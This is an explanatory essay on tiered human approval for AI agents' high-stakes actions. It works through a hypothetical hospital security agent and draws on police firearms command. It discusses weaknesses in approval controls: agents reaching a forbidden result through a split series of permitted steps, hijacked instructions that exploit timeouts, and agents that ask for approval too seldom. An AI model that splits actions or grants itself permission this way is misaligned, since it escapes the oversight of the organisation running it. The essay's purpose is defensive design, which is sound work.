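# Tiered Authorisation for Urgent and Deliberative High-Stakes Actions by AI Agents

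## Approval of AI agents' actions, and what urgency changes

Tiered authorisation is a method of controlling what an AI agent may do. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in sequence, such as sending an email, changing a database or disconnecting a server. The organisation running the agent sorts its possible actions into classes and decides who must approve the actions in each class and when. The approval chain is the ordered set of people and automatic checks required to approve an action beforehand or confirm it afterwards.

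Most published approval chains for agents guard only against an agent doing something harmful before anyone can stop it. They add review as the stakes rise, which works well for actions that can wait. But some high-stakes actions lose their value with time, or waiting itself does damage, as when an intruder is moving through a computer network. An organisation that has to authorise such actions needs both a deliberative route, on which an action waits until people have fully reviewed it, and an urgent route, which shortens, simplifies or postpones review.

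### From a tool call to an action

The language model inside an agent only produces text. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe how that text leads to actions. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, it writes a structured call that gives the tool's name and input values. The host, the ordinary program around the model, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. Surapani and colleagues count every such request as a tool invocation, whether it reads a file or deletes one. They argue that authorisation should happen at each invocation, not at the start of a session, because a broad credential issued at the start may cover far more than the person who set the task meant to delegate.

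Software can pause between an agent's call to a tool and the execution of that call. In the scheme described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the program records an interruption instead of running it, and saves the state of the work. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes. The developer can store the saved state, so the review may take a minute or a week. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts agents, offers a gate that can hold a task for months or longer. In the design in *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, a person's approval updates the information the software uses to decide, and the software then evaluates the action again instead of releasing it directly. An approval therefore has no effect if the policy has changed in the meantime.

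A survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products differ in what makes an agent pause for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before every action in its default mode. OpenAI's Codex asks only when an action would reach outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from mistakes. Other products follow rules that the user writes, and Microsoft's Agent Framework supports agents that escalate when their confidence falls below a threshold. None of these triggers depends on how long the action can wait, unless a user writes such a rule.

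### Three tiers, and what silence means

A common scheme has three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically. Medium-risk actions also proceed, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for customers who build agents, sets out these tiers, as does Roitman's (2026) textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

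Other authors also sort actions by whether they need human approval, but use different mechanisms. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first applies rules for what to block, then rules for what to allow, and sends the remaining actions to a person. They classify actions by reversibility and impact. The framework in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also sends novel actions, actions with effects outside the organisation, and actions taken with low confidence to human reviewers. The security agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) may take reversible containment measures once a second, "critic" agent has checked the evidence, while irreversible network changes wait for a human operator.

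This agreement is reasonable because an organisation can usually tolerate a mistake that it can undo, and reviewers who face too many prompts begin to approve by reflex. It therefore makes sense to save their attention for actions that can't be undone.

Any scheme that asks a person for approval also needs a rule for when no answer comes. The usual rule is that silence means no, or not yet:

- OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to make the system "fail closed", that is, to block the action, if review times out or becomes unavailable.
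- Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for software that intercepts agents' actions, makes denial the default on timeout and forbids letting a deferred action through because time ran out.
- *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide control of agents, has an unanswered request end in "Terminate or Hold".
- AWS treats a workflow with no timeout as a mistake, since the agent may stall indefinitely. Its remedy is to pass the request to a second reviewer or to fall back on a "safe default".

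Practice is less uniform than this list suggests. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the manual for an agent that can run commands on its user's computer, says the software denies a command by default if the approval prompt times out or reaches nobody. But the prompts are off by default. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design note, sets the goal that only an explicit "allow" should count as permission, and acknowledges that some current settings can still turn a timeout into an approval.

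For most actions, the strict rule is right. If no one answers an agent's request to delete a database, the agent should not delete it. The rule also helps with security. Errico assumes that an attacker may have taken control of the agent's instructions, and if silence meant consent, the attacker could get an action approved by sending the request when no one was likely to answer.

### When waiting does harm

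Denial on timeout is safe only if little changes while the action waits, which is not the case during an intrusion. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for automated network defence, notes that the best time to act is almost never when certainty is highest, because by then the attacker has moved ahead. Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, with more false alarms and more disruption to legitimate work.

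There are two harms to weigh, and the first is the harm of a wrong action. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for setting the operating limits of cyber-defence agents, gives a hypothetical example. An agent detects mass renaming of files on a critical server, a typical sign of ransomware, and cuts the server off. But the renaming was an approved data migration, and the agent has disrupted a service that customers were using. The proposed remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware before any containment, which would prevent some such errors, but gathering those signs would take time.

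The other harm is that of a late action. It is measured by the cost of delay, which is the loss caused by each unit of time that a justified action waits. The three-tier scheme sorts actions by risk and reversibility, which describe what happens if the agent acts but not what happens if it doesn't. Denying an action when its review times out therefore removes the harm of a wrong action but does not limit the harm of a late one. Human review can account for most of the wait. In *SENTINEL-RL*, the algorithmic part of the decision takes less than a tenth of a second.

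Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured both harms in a simulated network modelled on Google's. When analysts reviewed every alert, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes. With automatic containment it was 8.9 minutes, but 2 of the 16 actions a day were wrongful, and the automatic system contained only 17 attacks where human review contained 32. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the time saved on the same attacks. The simulation also assumes complete logs from every system, which real networks seldom have. Even so, it gives a fair idea of how faster containment can reduce accuracy, both by blocking legitimate activity and by leaving some attacks uncontained.

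The three-tier scheme can require human approval, its slowest step, when there is the least time for it. In one of the case studies by Huang and Zhou, an agent has five minutes to handle alerts for a telecoms network. It repairs faults graded P3 and P4 itself and must escalate P1 and P2, which in the usual grading are the most severe. That may well be the right division, since a bad repair to a core system could be worse than the fault. But it works only if someone answers within the five minutes, which the classification doesn't ensure. Their hospital triage case allows only sixty seconds, but there the agent just makes recommendations, and a nurse is already attending to the patient.

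Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sorts actions by time-criticality as well as by consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure to attackers. People approve an "envelope" of reversible actions in advance, the agent takes those at machine speed, and an audit follows. Any action outside the envelope joins a queue, and if it cannot wait, the agent may not take it at all. This position is coherent and surely correct for some actions, but it requires the organisation to accept the full harm of delay for every urgent action outside the envelope.

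### A hospital's security agent

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group runs a security agent that watches its network for intruders. The agent can read logs, isolate one workstation from the network, disconnect the prescribing server, or wipe that server and rebuild it from a clean copy. Doctors use the prescribing server to order drugs, and nurses use it to see what to give.

Three of these actions are fairly easy to classify. The agent can read logs freely because doing so changes nothing, though the logs may hold private data. Isolating a workstation inconveniences its user, but they can normally move to another and a technician can reverse the step in minutes, so the agent can proceed and notify someone. Wiping the server destroys whatever is on it, including traces of how the intruder got in, so it should wait for careful review. It usually can wait, because a server that is already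 off the network poses little danger to other machines while people decide.

The hard decision is whether to take the prescribing server off the network. If an intruder is about to reach it, disconnecting it may stop them from stealing, encrypting or altering every prescription in the group. If the alarm is false, or the intruder was heading elsewhere, the hospital has cut off its wards needlessly. Staff would have to rely on paper and memory, and some patients would get drugs late or get the wrong ones.

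The published schemes disagree on which tier disconnecting the server belongs to. Under AWS's wording, it is high-risk and needs approval. Under *SENTINEL-RL*'s, it looks like a reversible containment measure, which the agent may take once the critic has checked the evidence. Both readings are defensible, because a technician can reconnect the server but cannot undo a dose that a patient missed while it was offline. Reconnection is not always quick, either. *BlueSTAR* points out that when an attacker holds a stolen credential, lifting a restriction early lets the attacker back in, while the operating cost of keeping it grows.

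If the agent asks for approval and nobody replies, it has no safe default, because leaving the server connected and disconnecting it can each injure patients. Someone has to compare the two harms beforehand, in numbers as far as possible.

### Four ways to authorise

The hospital has four ways to give permission, which differ in when a person decides about the particular action and in what happens if that person does not respond.

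| Way to authorise | When a person decides | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing authority | In advance, for a whole class of actions | No request goes out, so the agent acts |
| Expedited approval | Before this action, faster than usual | The action does not happen |
| Provisional authority | After this action has begun, by a deadline | The permission lapses |
| Full deliberation | Before this action, after complete review | The action does not happen |

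Standing authority is permission given in advance for a defined class of actions under stated conditions, and renewed periodically. The lowest tier of the three-tier scheme and Ghanem's envelope are both simple forms of it. How tightly the class is defined matters most. When an OpenClaw user chooses to always allow a command, the permission covers only that exact command, with the same arguments, in one directory. Another permanent grant in OpenClaw, for certain connected tools, covers a tool with any arguments. For the hospital agent, "isolate any single workstation that shows two independent signs of intrusion" is a class that managers can think through before an emergency.

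Expedited approval is review that still comes before the action but is done faster than usual. A duty manager with authority over the server might decide by phone in three minutes, from a short summary of the evidence. Preparation can shorten the wait further. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a pass that records approval of one exact action, works once and soon expires. When the action is requested, the software only checks that the request matches the pass and that the pass is still valid. A security team that suspected an intrusion at midnight could obtain a pass to disconnect the prescribing server in case the intruder reached it. The method suits foreseeable actions, but *ZeroGate* acknowledges that the preparation may simply add delay when a task needs immediate execution.

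Provisional authority is permission to act immediately, which lapses unless a higher or independent authority confirms it by a deadline. This confirmation is called ratification. Here the agent disconnects the server first, and the duty manager has, say, fifteen minutes to ratify the step.

People often call both of these "emergency approval", but only expedited approval lets the manager prevent the disconnection. Under provisional authority, the wards have already lost the server by the time the manager gets the call, and the manager can only decide how long the disconnection lasts.

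Provisional authority expires if nobody reviews the action, whereas under the "notify" tier an action stands if nobody responds. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots, also describes modes of human control in which the robot's permission does not expire for lack of review. In one, a person may interrupt the robot at any time, and in another, a person only inspects the record afterwards. Provisional authority need not break Errico's rule against approval by timeout, because the agent acts on a limited permission that the organisation granted beforehand, and that permission expires with time.

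Wiping the server requires full deliberation. Full deliberation will often be too slow for taking the server off the network, but an unconditional standing authority would let a detector that is sometimes wrong disrupt the wards' prescriptions. The choice between expedited approval and provisional authority then depends largely on whether someone who can speak for both the wards and the network will reliably answer the phone in time.

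## Sorting actions by harm, reversibility and cost of delay

An organisation can compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of a late one before an emergency. It lists the agent's possible actions, estimates the harm of each if it is wrong, tests whether someone could undo it and how fast, estimates the cost of delay, and then assigns the action an authorisation route. Most published schemes leave out the cost of delay. Roitman's escalation rule, for instance, depends only on the chance of success, whether the action is irreversible and whether it exceeds a spending limit.

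### The procedure

The list needs to distinguish between actions performed with the same tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, grades each call by its reversibility and by how much it could affect, so a narrow search and a bulk export can fall in different tiers even when the same tool performs both. For the hospital agent, "isolate one workstation" and "isolate every workstation on a ward" should be separate entries. The list also needs an entry for unforeseen actions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of reversibility for agents' actions and put any call their software doesn't recognise in the strictest class.

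The estimate of harm should include harm to the people who depend on a system as well as to the system itself. It also has to be in the same unit as the cost of delay, usually money. Putting a price on missed doses is uncomfortable, but a hospital already weighs them implicitly against the cost of delay when it assigns an action that could cause them to any tier.

Reversibility requires more than an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can already write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring the old state can destroy later work. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file always erased any later edit. If the hospital restored the prescribing server from last night's copy, it would lose every prescription written since.

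The speed of reversal also matters. Ghanem requires that actions inside the pre-approved envelope be reversible "on a timescale the organisation can tolerate", and *SecODD* would suspend an agent's authority if a rehearsal of the reversal fails or takes too long. Reversal also cannot recover the time that has passed. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, treats that time as a sunk cost.

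Grading actions this way involves a lot of judgement. *Can You Undo It?* reports that when one of its two authors reviewed 148 draft ratings with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a stricter class. The classes are also broad, and any change to a system's availability falls in the second-strictest one, where the agent must ask each time. By default, isolating one workstation would get the same class as disconnecting the prescribing server, though an organisation may lower the class if it records a reason.

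To assess the cost of delay, the hospital should estimate the loss per minute and when that loss starts and stops. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, model the loss as rising until a deadline, after which further delay adds nothing to it. Similarly, waiting during an intrusion may do little harm while the intruder is far from the server, a lot as they approach, and no more once they have encrypted it.

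| Action | Harm if wrong | Undoing it | Cost of delay | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read logs | Very low, apart from privacy | Nothing to undo | Moderate, since later decisions need the evidence | Standing authority |
| Isolate one workstation | Low: the user moves to another machine | Minutes | High if the intruder is spreading from it | Standing authority, with a cap on numbers |
| Disconnect the prescribing server | High: late or wrong doses across the group | Often minutes for the connection, never for a missed dose | High once the intruder is close | Expedited approval if someone can answer in time, otherwise provisional authority |
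| Wipe and rebuild the server | Very high: lost records and evidence | Only as far as the last good copy | Low once the server is off the network | Full deliberation |

### When prior review pays

The route for the server depends on what "in time" means, and a short calculation can give an answer. Suppose the agent is ready to act, and the hospital can either let it act at once or make it wait for a reviewer.

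Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and H the harm it then does. If review catches a share d of wrong actions, it saves p·d·H on average. The action is right with probability 1−p, and in that case review can only do damage. The reviewer refuses right actions at a rate r, and each refusal loses the benefit B that the action would have brought. Review also takes t minutes, and each minute costs c. Prior review therefore pays when

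p·d·H > (1−p)(r·B + c·t)

As a simplification, the formula treats delay as harmful only when the action was right, because nobody loses by waiting to make a mistake. It also counts a loss from delay for refused actions, even though those have already lost their whole benefit. An exact version would multiply c·t by 1−r, which changes little when refusals are rare.

Research on deferral uses a rule of the same form. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should hand a decision to an expert when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. In authorisation, the expert's loss comes from missed errors and mistaken refusals, and the loss from asking is mostly lost time.

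Some designs for checks before action treat the cost of delay as negligible. For example, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) accepts occasional refusal of valid actions because the agent can try again. That is reasonable for a malformed database command, but much less so for a disconnection that has to happen before an intruder arrives.

### The prescribing server in figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the agent's requests to disconnect the server are wrong (p = 0.05) and that review catches 70% of those (d = 0.7). A wrong disconnection costs £400,000, and a correct one saves £100,000 if it happens immediately. Reviewers refuse 2% of correct requests, and each minute of delay costs £2,000.

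Review then saves 0.05 × 0.7 × £400,000, or £14,000. It costs 0.95 × (£2,000 + £2,000t), which is £1,900 plus £1,900 for every minute of delay. The cost equals the saving at about 6.4 minutes, so the hospital should wait for a duty manager who can decide in three minutes, but not for one who needs fifteen. Correcting for the overlap would add about eight seconds to the limit.

If one request in four is wrong, review saves £70,000 and costs £1,500 plus £1,500 a minute, so the limit rises to about 46 minutes. At one in eight, the limit would be 19 minutes. The limit therefore depends heavily on the alarm's reliability, which, unlike the other figures, can change from one alarm to the next.

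The rule compares review with immediate action, so it leaves out the option of not acting. At p = 0.25, disconnecting the server immediately gains £100,000 three times in four and loses £400,000 otherwise, an average loss of £25,000. The agent should not do that without review, however slow the reviewer is. Even a reviewed disconnection stops being worthwhile after 29 minutes, because too much of the benefit has gone by then. With these figures, immediate action beats inaction only if p is below 0.2, so denying unanswered requests is the right default when p is above 0.2. When p is well below 0.2, denying them loses more money on average than allowing them.

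A fast reviewer can also be too cautious. If reviewers refused 15% of correct requests instead of 2%, review at p = 0.05 would not be worthwhile even if it took no time.

### How long an answer takes

The review time t depends on where the reviewer is and what else they have to do. Scerri and colleagues, who built software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group, estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour when reached on a handheld device. If hospital managers took about as long, expedited approval would just meet the 6.4-minute limit when the manager was at a desk and far exceed it when the manager was reached on a handheld device.

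In an early version of the system, an assistant that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. In the later mathematical model, the agent takes a decision back only when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. Under this model, if losses rise steadily and an answer is always equally likely in the next minute, an agent that was right to start waiting should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when losses accelerate or when silence suggests that nobody is there.

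An agent may wait longer for an answer when other requests need one too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each task has a "delay weight", equivalent to c. An agent can ask, search for the answer itself or get on with other work. In this model, an agent's own uncertainty is not enough to determine whether it should ask, and no ranking that scores each task separately is optimal, because every question delays the others. The paper proposes a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and 18–31% below that of three standard rules.

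The most useful result for approvals is that the person should answer the question with the highest delay weight first when only they can resolve the open questions and the agents have no other work left. A hospital could order its approval queue the same way. However, the model assumes that every answer is correct, and its agents ask for information rather than permission, so it has no equivalent of r or d. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also counts the costs of expert review and of waiting in a queue. Its system uses expert feedback to learn how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence, which is one way to estimate p.

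### Holding actions

The agent can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting by taking a holding action, a limited, reversible step that contains a danger while people review the larger decision. The hospital agent might block every connection to the prescribing server except those from ward terminals. Doctors could still prescribe, but an intruder elsewhere on the network would find it harder to get in.

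Suppose this step costs £1,500 in disruption whether or not the alarm is real, and cuts the cost of delay from £2,000 a minute to £400. At p = 0.05, reviewing the full disconnection is then worthwhile if it takes up to 28 minutes, instead of 6.4. Holding first is better than waiting without a hold whenever the review will take more than about a minute. It is now worth waiting fifteen minutes for the duty manager, and the hospital may not need provisional authority for the full disconnection.

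The model by Scerri and colleagues includes actions that give a person more time to reply but have drawbacks of their own. The agent should take one only if it expects the reduction in harm from waiting to outweigh those drawbacks. In one version of the model, such an action is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer or will never answer.

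Each repetition also needs its own justification. One of the assistants postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because the rule it had learned left out the nuisance to everyone else. An agent that kept renewing a network restriction could make the same mistake, so the permission should limit renewals. As *BlueSTAR* notes, blocking access does not remove the underlying threat, so someone still has to make the larger decision.

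### Why protective actions are not harmless

A protective purpose is not enough to put a holding action, or any other defensive action, in the lowest tier. The wards lose the prescribing server whether an attacker or the hospital's own agent takes it offline. In the example, a wrong disconnection does four times as much harm as a correct one prevents. Even the milder restriction could do harm if it stopped allergy records or laboratory results from reaching prescribers.

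*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests defensive agents on a practice network and penalises them for the disruption they cause. The penalty for shutting down an application depends on how important it is to keep that machine available. Restricting the machine's network connections carries half that penalty. This ratio is an assumption, and a hospital should make its own estimate, but it is a better starting point than assuming that the restriction does no harm.

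Erring on the side of protection works when one of the two possible errors is mild. Huang and Zhou recommend it for emergency triage, where sending a critical patient to the waiting room is far worse than overstating a patient's urgency. In deciding whether to disconnect the prescribing server, both errors are serious. An attacker could also fake an intrusion to make the hospital cut its own wards off from the server.

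### Where the rule fails

For a new kind of attack, nobody knows p, the probability that the alarm is wrong, but the hospital can still calculate the value of p at which its decision would change. If review takes fifteen minutes and there is no holding action, reviewing before acting is better when p exceeds about 10%. Staff then only need to judge whether such alarms are wrong more than one time in ten, which is easier than estimating p exactly, though they may still get it wrong.

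The hospital can measure d by planting wrong requests among the real ones. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for choosing AI projects to fund, calculates that reviewers must catch 29 out of 29 planted errors to show that they catch at least 90%. For the 70% assumed here, the same formula requires them to catch nine out of nine.

The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for these estimates. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. This matters particularly in the setup modelled in *The Oversight Game* (2025), where the human cannot override an agent that has chosen to act, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. The organisation should therefore use the rule to set routes in advance, and the agent should not use it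 to grant itself permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that offer help unprompted, similarly holds that no gain in usefulness can make up for missing authorisation.

**Catastrophic or irreversible harm.** A low expected loss can hide a small chance of disaster. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, requires a low expected loss and also limits the probability of a loss above a set size. The hospital could likewise set a maximum acceptable chance that an unreviewed action kills a patient, whatever the expected saving.

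*Metis AI* (2026), an essay on tasks that resist automation, also takes an economic argument for caution from Arrow and Fisher and from Dixit and Pindyck. An irreversible act gives up the chance to respond to later information, so it should meet a higher threshold than its expected value alone implies. But the argument assumes the decision-maker can choose when to act, and during an intrusion the attacker takes much of that choice away. Waiting can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall stolen records. The limit on catastrophe should therefore apply to waiting as well as to acting. If both options exceed the limit, no choice of route will help, and the hospital has to reduce the harm, for example by keeping an offline copy of current prescriptions on every ward.

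Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study a learning agent that may make irreparable errors and can ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. This is good support for asking for help in unfamiliar situations. However, the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, so the proof doesn't cover emergencies in which the answer comes too late.

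**Many small actions.** The rule applies to one action at a time, so it can allow a thousand actions whose total harm is unacceptable. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* multiplies the number of cases by the error rate, the share of errors that get past review and the loss from each, then compares the result with the loss the organisation will accept in a year. In its example, no review is necessary up to about 411 cases a day, but at 1,644 a day review has to stop three-quarters of the errors.

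Simple multiplication may even understate the problem, because isolating the first workstation on a ward is a nuisance, but isolating the last one leaves the staff with no computer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a related model of how much to review, in which errors spread through other unreviewed actions, so the expected harm per action rises with the share that goes unreviewed. The model has no term for delay, but it supports capping the number of actions under a standing authority. For the hospital, the cap should apply to each ward as well as to the whole group.

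**Split actions.** An agent can also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps, whether by accident, in pursuit of its task or because an attacker is directing it. If the hospital agent isolates every workstation that uses the prescribing server, it has in effect disconnected the server without asking anyone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) argues that each step needs permission and that the sequence as a whole must also meet its own conditions, including a limit on cumulative risk. For example, an institution may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that several agents can together carry out an action that none of them could perform alone, so any count of cumulative risk has to cover all of them.

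Waghmare and Sufi tested one control that takes earlier steps into account. Once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out requires approval, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs and found that this control would have paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a control that only separated reading from writing. It added nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler control made across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches depended on treating retrieving a web page as a possible way to leak data, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of splitting.

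The hospital can protect itself most directly by defining the restricted action by its effect. Any set of steps that leaves a ward unable to reach its prescriptions would then count as disconnecting the server and go through the same authorisation process, whichever commands or agents were involved.

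## Deciding who may authorise: the example of police firearms command

Once the hospital has given each action a route, it has to decide whose approval counts and what happens if that person is asleep or already busy with the same incident. British police forces face the same problem with armed officers, who may kill an innocent person if they are sent on bad information or find someone already dead if they are sent too late. Police rules therefore cover both raids planned for weeks and calls that leave commanders a minute to decide.

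### Three commanders

The College of Policing's *Command* (2013), last updated in August 2025, is guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales. It divides authority over an armed operation among three roles:

- The strategic firearms commander sets the objectives and any limits on tactics, and keeps overall responsibility.
- The tactical firearms commander turns the objectives into a plan and directs the response.
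- An operational firearms commander leads a group of officers who carry out part of the plan.

Authorised firearms officers, whom a chief officer has selected, trained and permitted to carry a gun, work under these commanders. The command roles depend on function, and a force may not choose its strategic and tactical commanders by rank alone.

In the hospital, the strategic role might go to an on-call director, who decides in advance what the response must protect and what it must never do. The duty manager would have the tactical role and decide whether to disconnect the prescribing server. A security engineer on shift would have the operational role, watching the agent and stopping it if it strays from the plan. The agent is like an armed officer in that it can do serious harm and acts under other people's authority.

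A senior doctor who phones the duty manager to demand the server back may outrank the manager but has no role in the chain. In police operations, the College requires commanders to record any advice or directive from an officer outside the command structure, and makes that officer accountable for it. A hospital could adopt the same rule.

### Three degrees of urgency

In a planned operation, the strategic commander must review the tactical commander's plan before authorising the deployment. The College of Policing's *Deployment of authorised firearms officers (AFOs)* (2013) also requires the tactical commander to consult a firearms tactical adviser while developing the plan. Armed officers deploy only after this full deliberation is complete.

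When an incident arises without warning, a tactical commander can authorise the deployment of armed officers. Chief officers must keep someone immediately available to make that decision, and this may be the force's control room supervisor. The strategic commander should hear of the deployment as soon as practicable and then ratify or rescind the authority. If they learn of the deployment only after the incident is over, they still review it.

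Armed officers should deploy on their own initiative if they believe a situation meets the criteria for deployment and if waiting for authority would endanger the public or themselves. They should then tell the control room as soon as they can, so that a tactical commander can review their actions, decide whether they should continue and inform a strategic commander.

A tactical commander's authority in a spontaneous incident is expedited approval, because it comes before the officers deploy. It is also provisional, because the strategic commander can withdraw it. But the guidance sets no fixed deadline and has no rule that the authority lapses if the strategic commander never responds. Police forces can probably tolerate this because commanders must regularly review whether they still need armed officers, and the officers can often see for themselves that a danger has passed. An agent that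 heard nothing more might leave the prescribing server disconnected all night, so the hospital needs a fixed deadline for ratification, like those in some emergency statutes.

A hospital should require both conditions of the rule on self-deployment: the evidence of an intrusion must meet the criteria for disconnecting the server, and waiting for approval must be harmful. The agent's own impression of urgency is not enough to establish the second, so the hospital could require a record that the software called the duty manager and a deputy, and that neither answered within the time limit for that action. The host program should send the report afterwards, so that reporting does not depend on the agent.

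### Carrying, deploying and firing

An officer who fires a gun needs permission to carry it, authority to deploy and a justification for the shot, and each has its own test.

According to the College of Policing's *Issue and carriage of firearms* (2013), a chief officer may grant standing authority to carry firearms for certain duties, such as crewing an armed response vehicle or protecting a public figure. Chief officers should review this authority every year, or when their force's assessment of armed threats shows a need. Other officers need specific authority, and each force must document who can give it.

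To authorise deployment, a commander needs "reason to suppose" that officers may have to protect themselves or others from someone who has a potentially lethal weapon or is otherwise very dangerous. The College describes this as a far lower level of knowledge than would justify using the weapons. Firing has to be absolutely necessary, and in most situations the individual officer makes that judgement.

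The tests become stricter as the possible harm increases. Sending armed officers has drawbacks, but it doesn't commit them to shooting anyone, and they rarely do. The Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) shows that police in England and Wales carried out 17,249 firearms operations in the year to March 2025 and fired at people in 4 incidents, about one operation in 4,300. Over ten years, the annual number of such incidents ranged from 2 to 13. Each incident counts once, however many shots officers fired, and the figures exclude accidental discharges and less lethal weapons such as Tasers. *Fatal shootings*, from the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the police, records four fatal police shootings in 2025/26, up from two the year before.

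The low rate of firing shows that a police service can have a low threshold for deploying armed officers without shooting often. It doesn't prove that the command rules work, since many of the people armed officers confront may never have been about to attack anyone.

Agent software often merges these permissions. An agent with an administrator's password can use it as soon as it decides to. The hospital could instead let the agent begin an emergency response when it has "reason to suppose" that there is an intruder. The agent would then collect logs, call the duty manager, prepare the disconnection commands and warn the wards to print their current prescriptions. It would still have no working credential for the disconnection, which would need stronger evidence and separate permission.

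The College of Policing's *Use of force, firearms and less lethal weapons* (2013) allows commanders to authorise a shot in only two circumstances. The first is when the commander has decisive information about an immediate threat to life but cannot share it with the officer, because there is no time or because the law or confidentiality prevents it. The second is a hostage situation in which a shot is absolutely necessary to save life. The commander uses a fixed phrase, either "critical shot authorised" or "conventional shot authorised", depending on the type of shot. The phrase permits but does not order the officer to fire, and the officer must still take account of what they can see.

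An approval for an agent should work the same way. If the duty manager approves the disconnection and a minute later the agent finds that the suspicious traffic is a scheduled backup, the agent should stop and report back. *Faramesh* similarly includes a second evaluation after approval, though its aim is to catch changes in policy.

The College also advises commanders not to set in advance a "tipping point" at which officers automatically have permission to fire. Officers might misinterpret a complicated condition or misunderstand a later change to it, and someone could die as a result. This is a serious objection to giving the hospital agent provisional authority, because that authority would also take effect when certain conditions hold.

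Part of the objection doesn't apply to AI agents, because software can follow a precise condition exactly as written and managers can update it everywhere at once, though the condition may still be wrong. The police can also manage without automatic permission because a trained officer is at the scene to judge, whereas the hospital may have only the agent at three in the morning. The objection is therefore a good reason to pay for someone to be on call, so that the hospital seldom has to rely on provisional authority.

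### Approving a plan and authorising its use

Police commanders make two decisions about a tactical plan. They approve it if they judge that it is proportionate and workable and will reduce the risk, but officers can't carry it out until a commander authorises its use. Often the strategic commander approves the plan and the tactical commander later authorises it, though in a spontaneous incident one commander may do both almost at once.

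This separation lets the hospital do most of the thinking before an emergency. Doctors, pharmacists and engineers can approve a plan for disconnecting the prescribing server, including how the wards will get their prescriptions in the meantime and who will reconnect it. At night, the duty manager only has to decide whether the plan covers the situation. Without such a plan, the manager would be unlikely to reach a decision by phone in three minutes.

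If a police plan changes fundamentally, such as by adding resources or using different tactics, the College of Policing treats it as a new plan that needs new approval. The definition of a fundamental change must be more exact for software, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try a series of substitute commands that each look minor. The hospital could require new approval whenever the agent would affect another system, use a tool or credential that the plan does not list, or exceed the plan's limits on time or number of machines. Replacing the agent's language model should also require new approval, because the approvers based their decision on how the old model behaved.

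Some threats to life leave no time to ask for authority. Commanders who expect such a threat should set the protocols and limits when they approve the plan. The hospital's plan should likewise specify what the agent may do if it loses contact with every approver. The plan might let the agent isolate workstations up to its usual cap and restrict the server to ward terminals while the system keeps trying to reach an approver.

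An agent may start sub-agents to carry out parts of its task. In the police, an operational commander makes decisions within an agreed level of responsibility and seeks approval for different tactics where time allows. Officers can't pass on their authority to use a weapon by handing the weapon to a colleague. Any officer who receives a weapon must be trained and currently authorised to use that type, and the force must record every issue, transfer and return.

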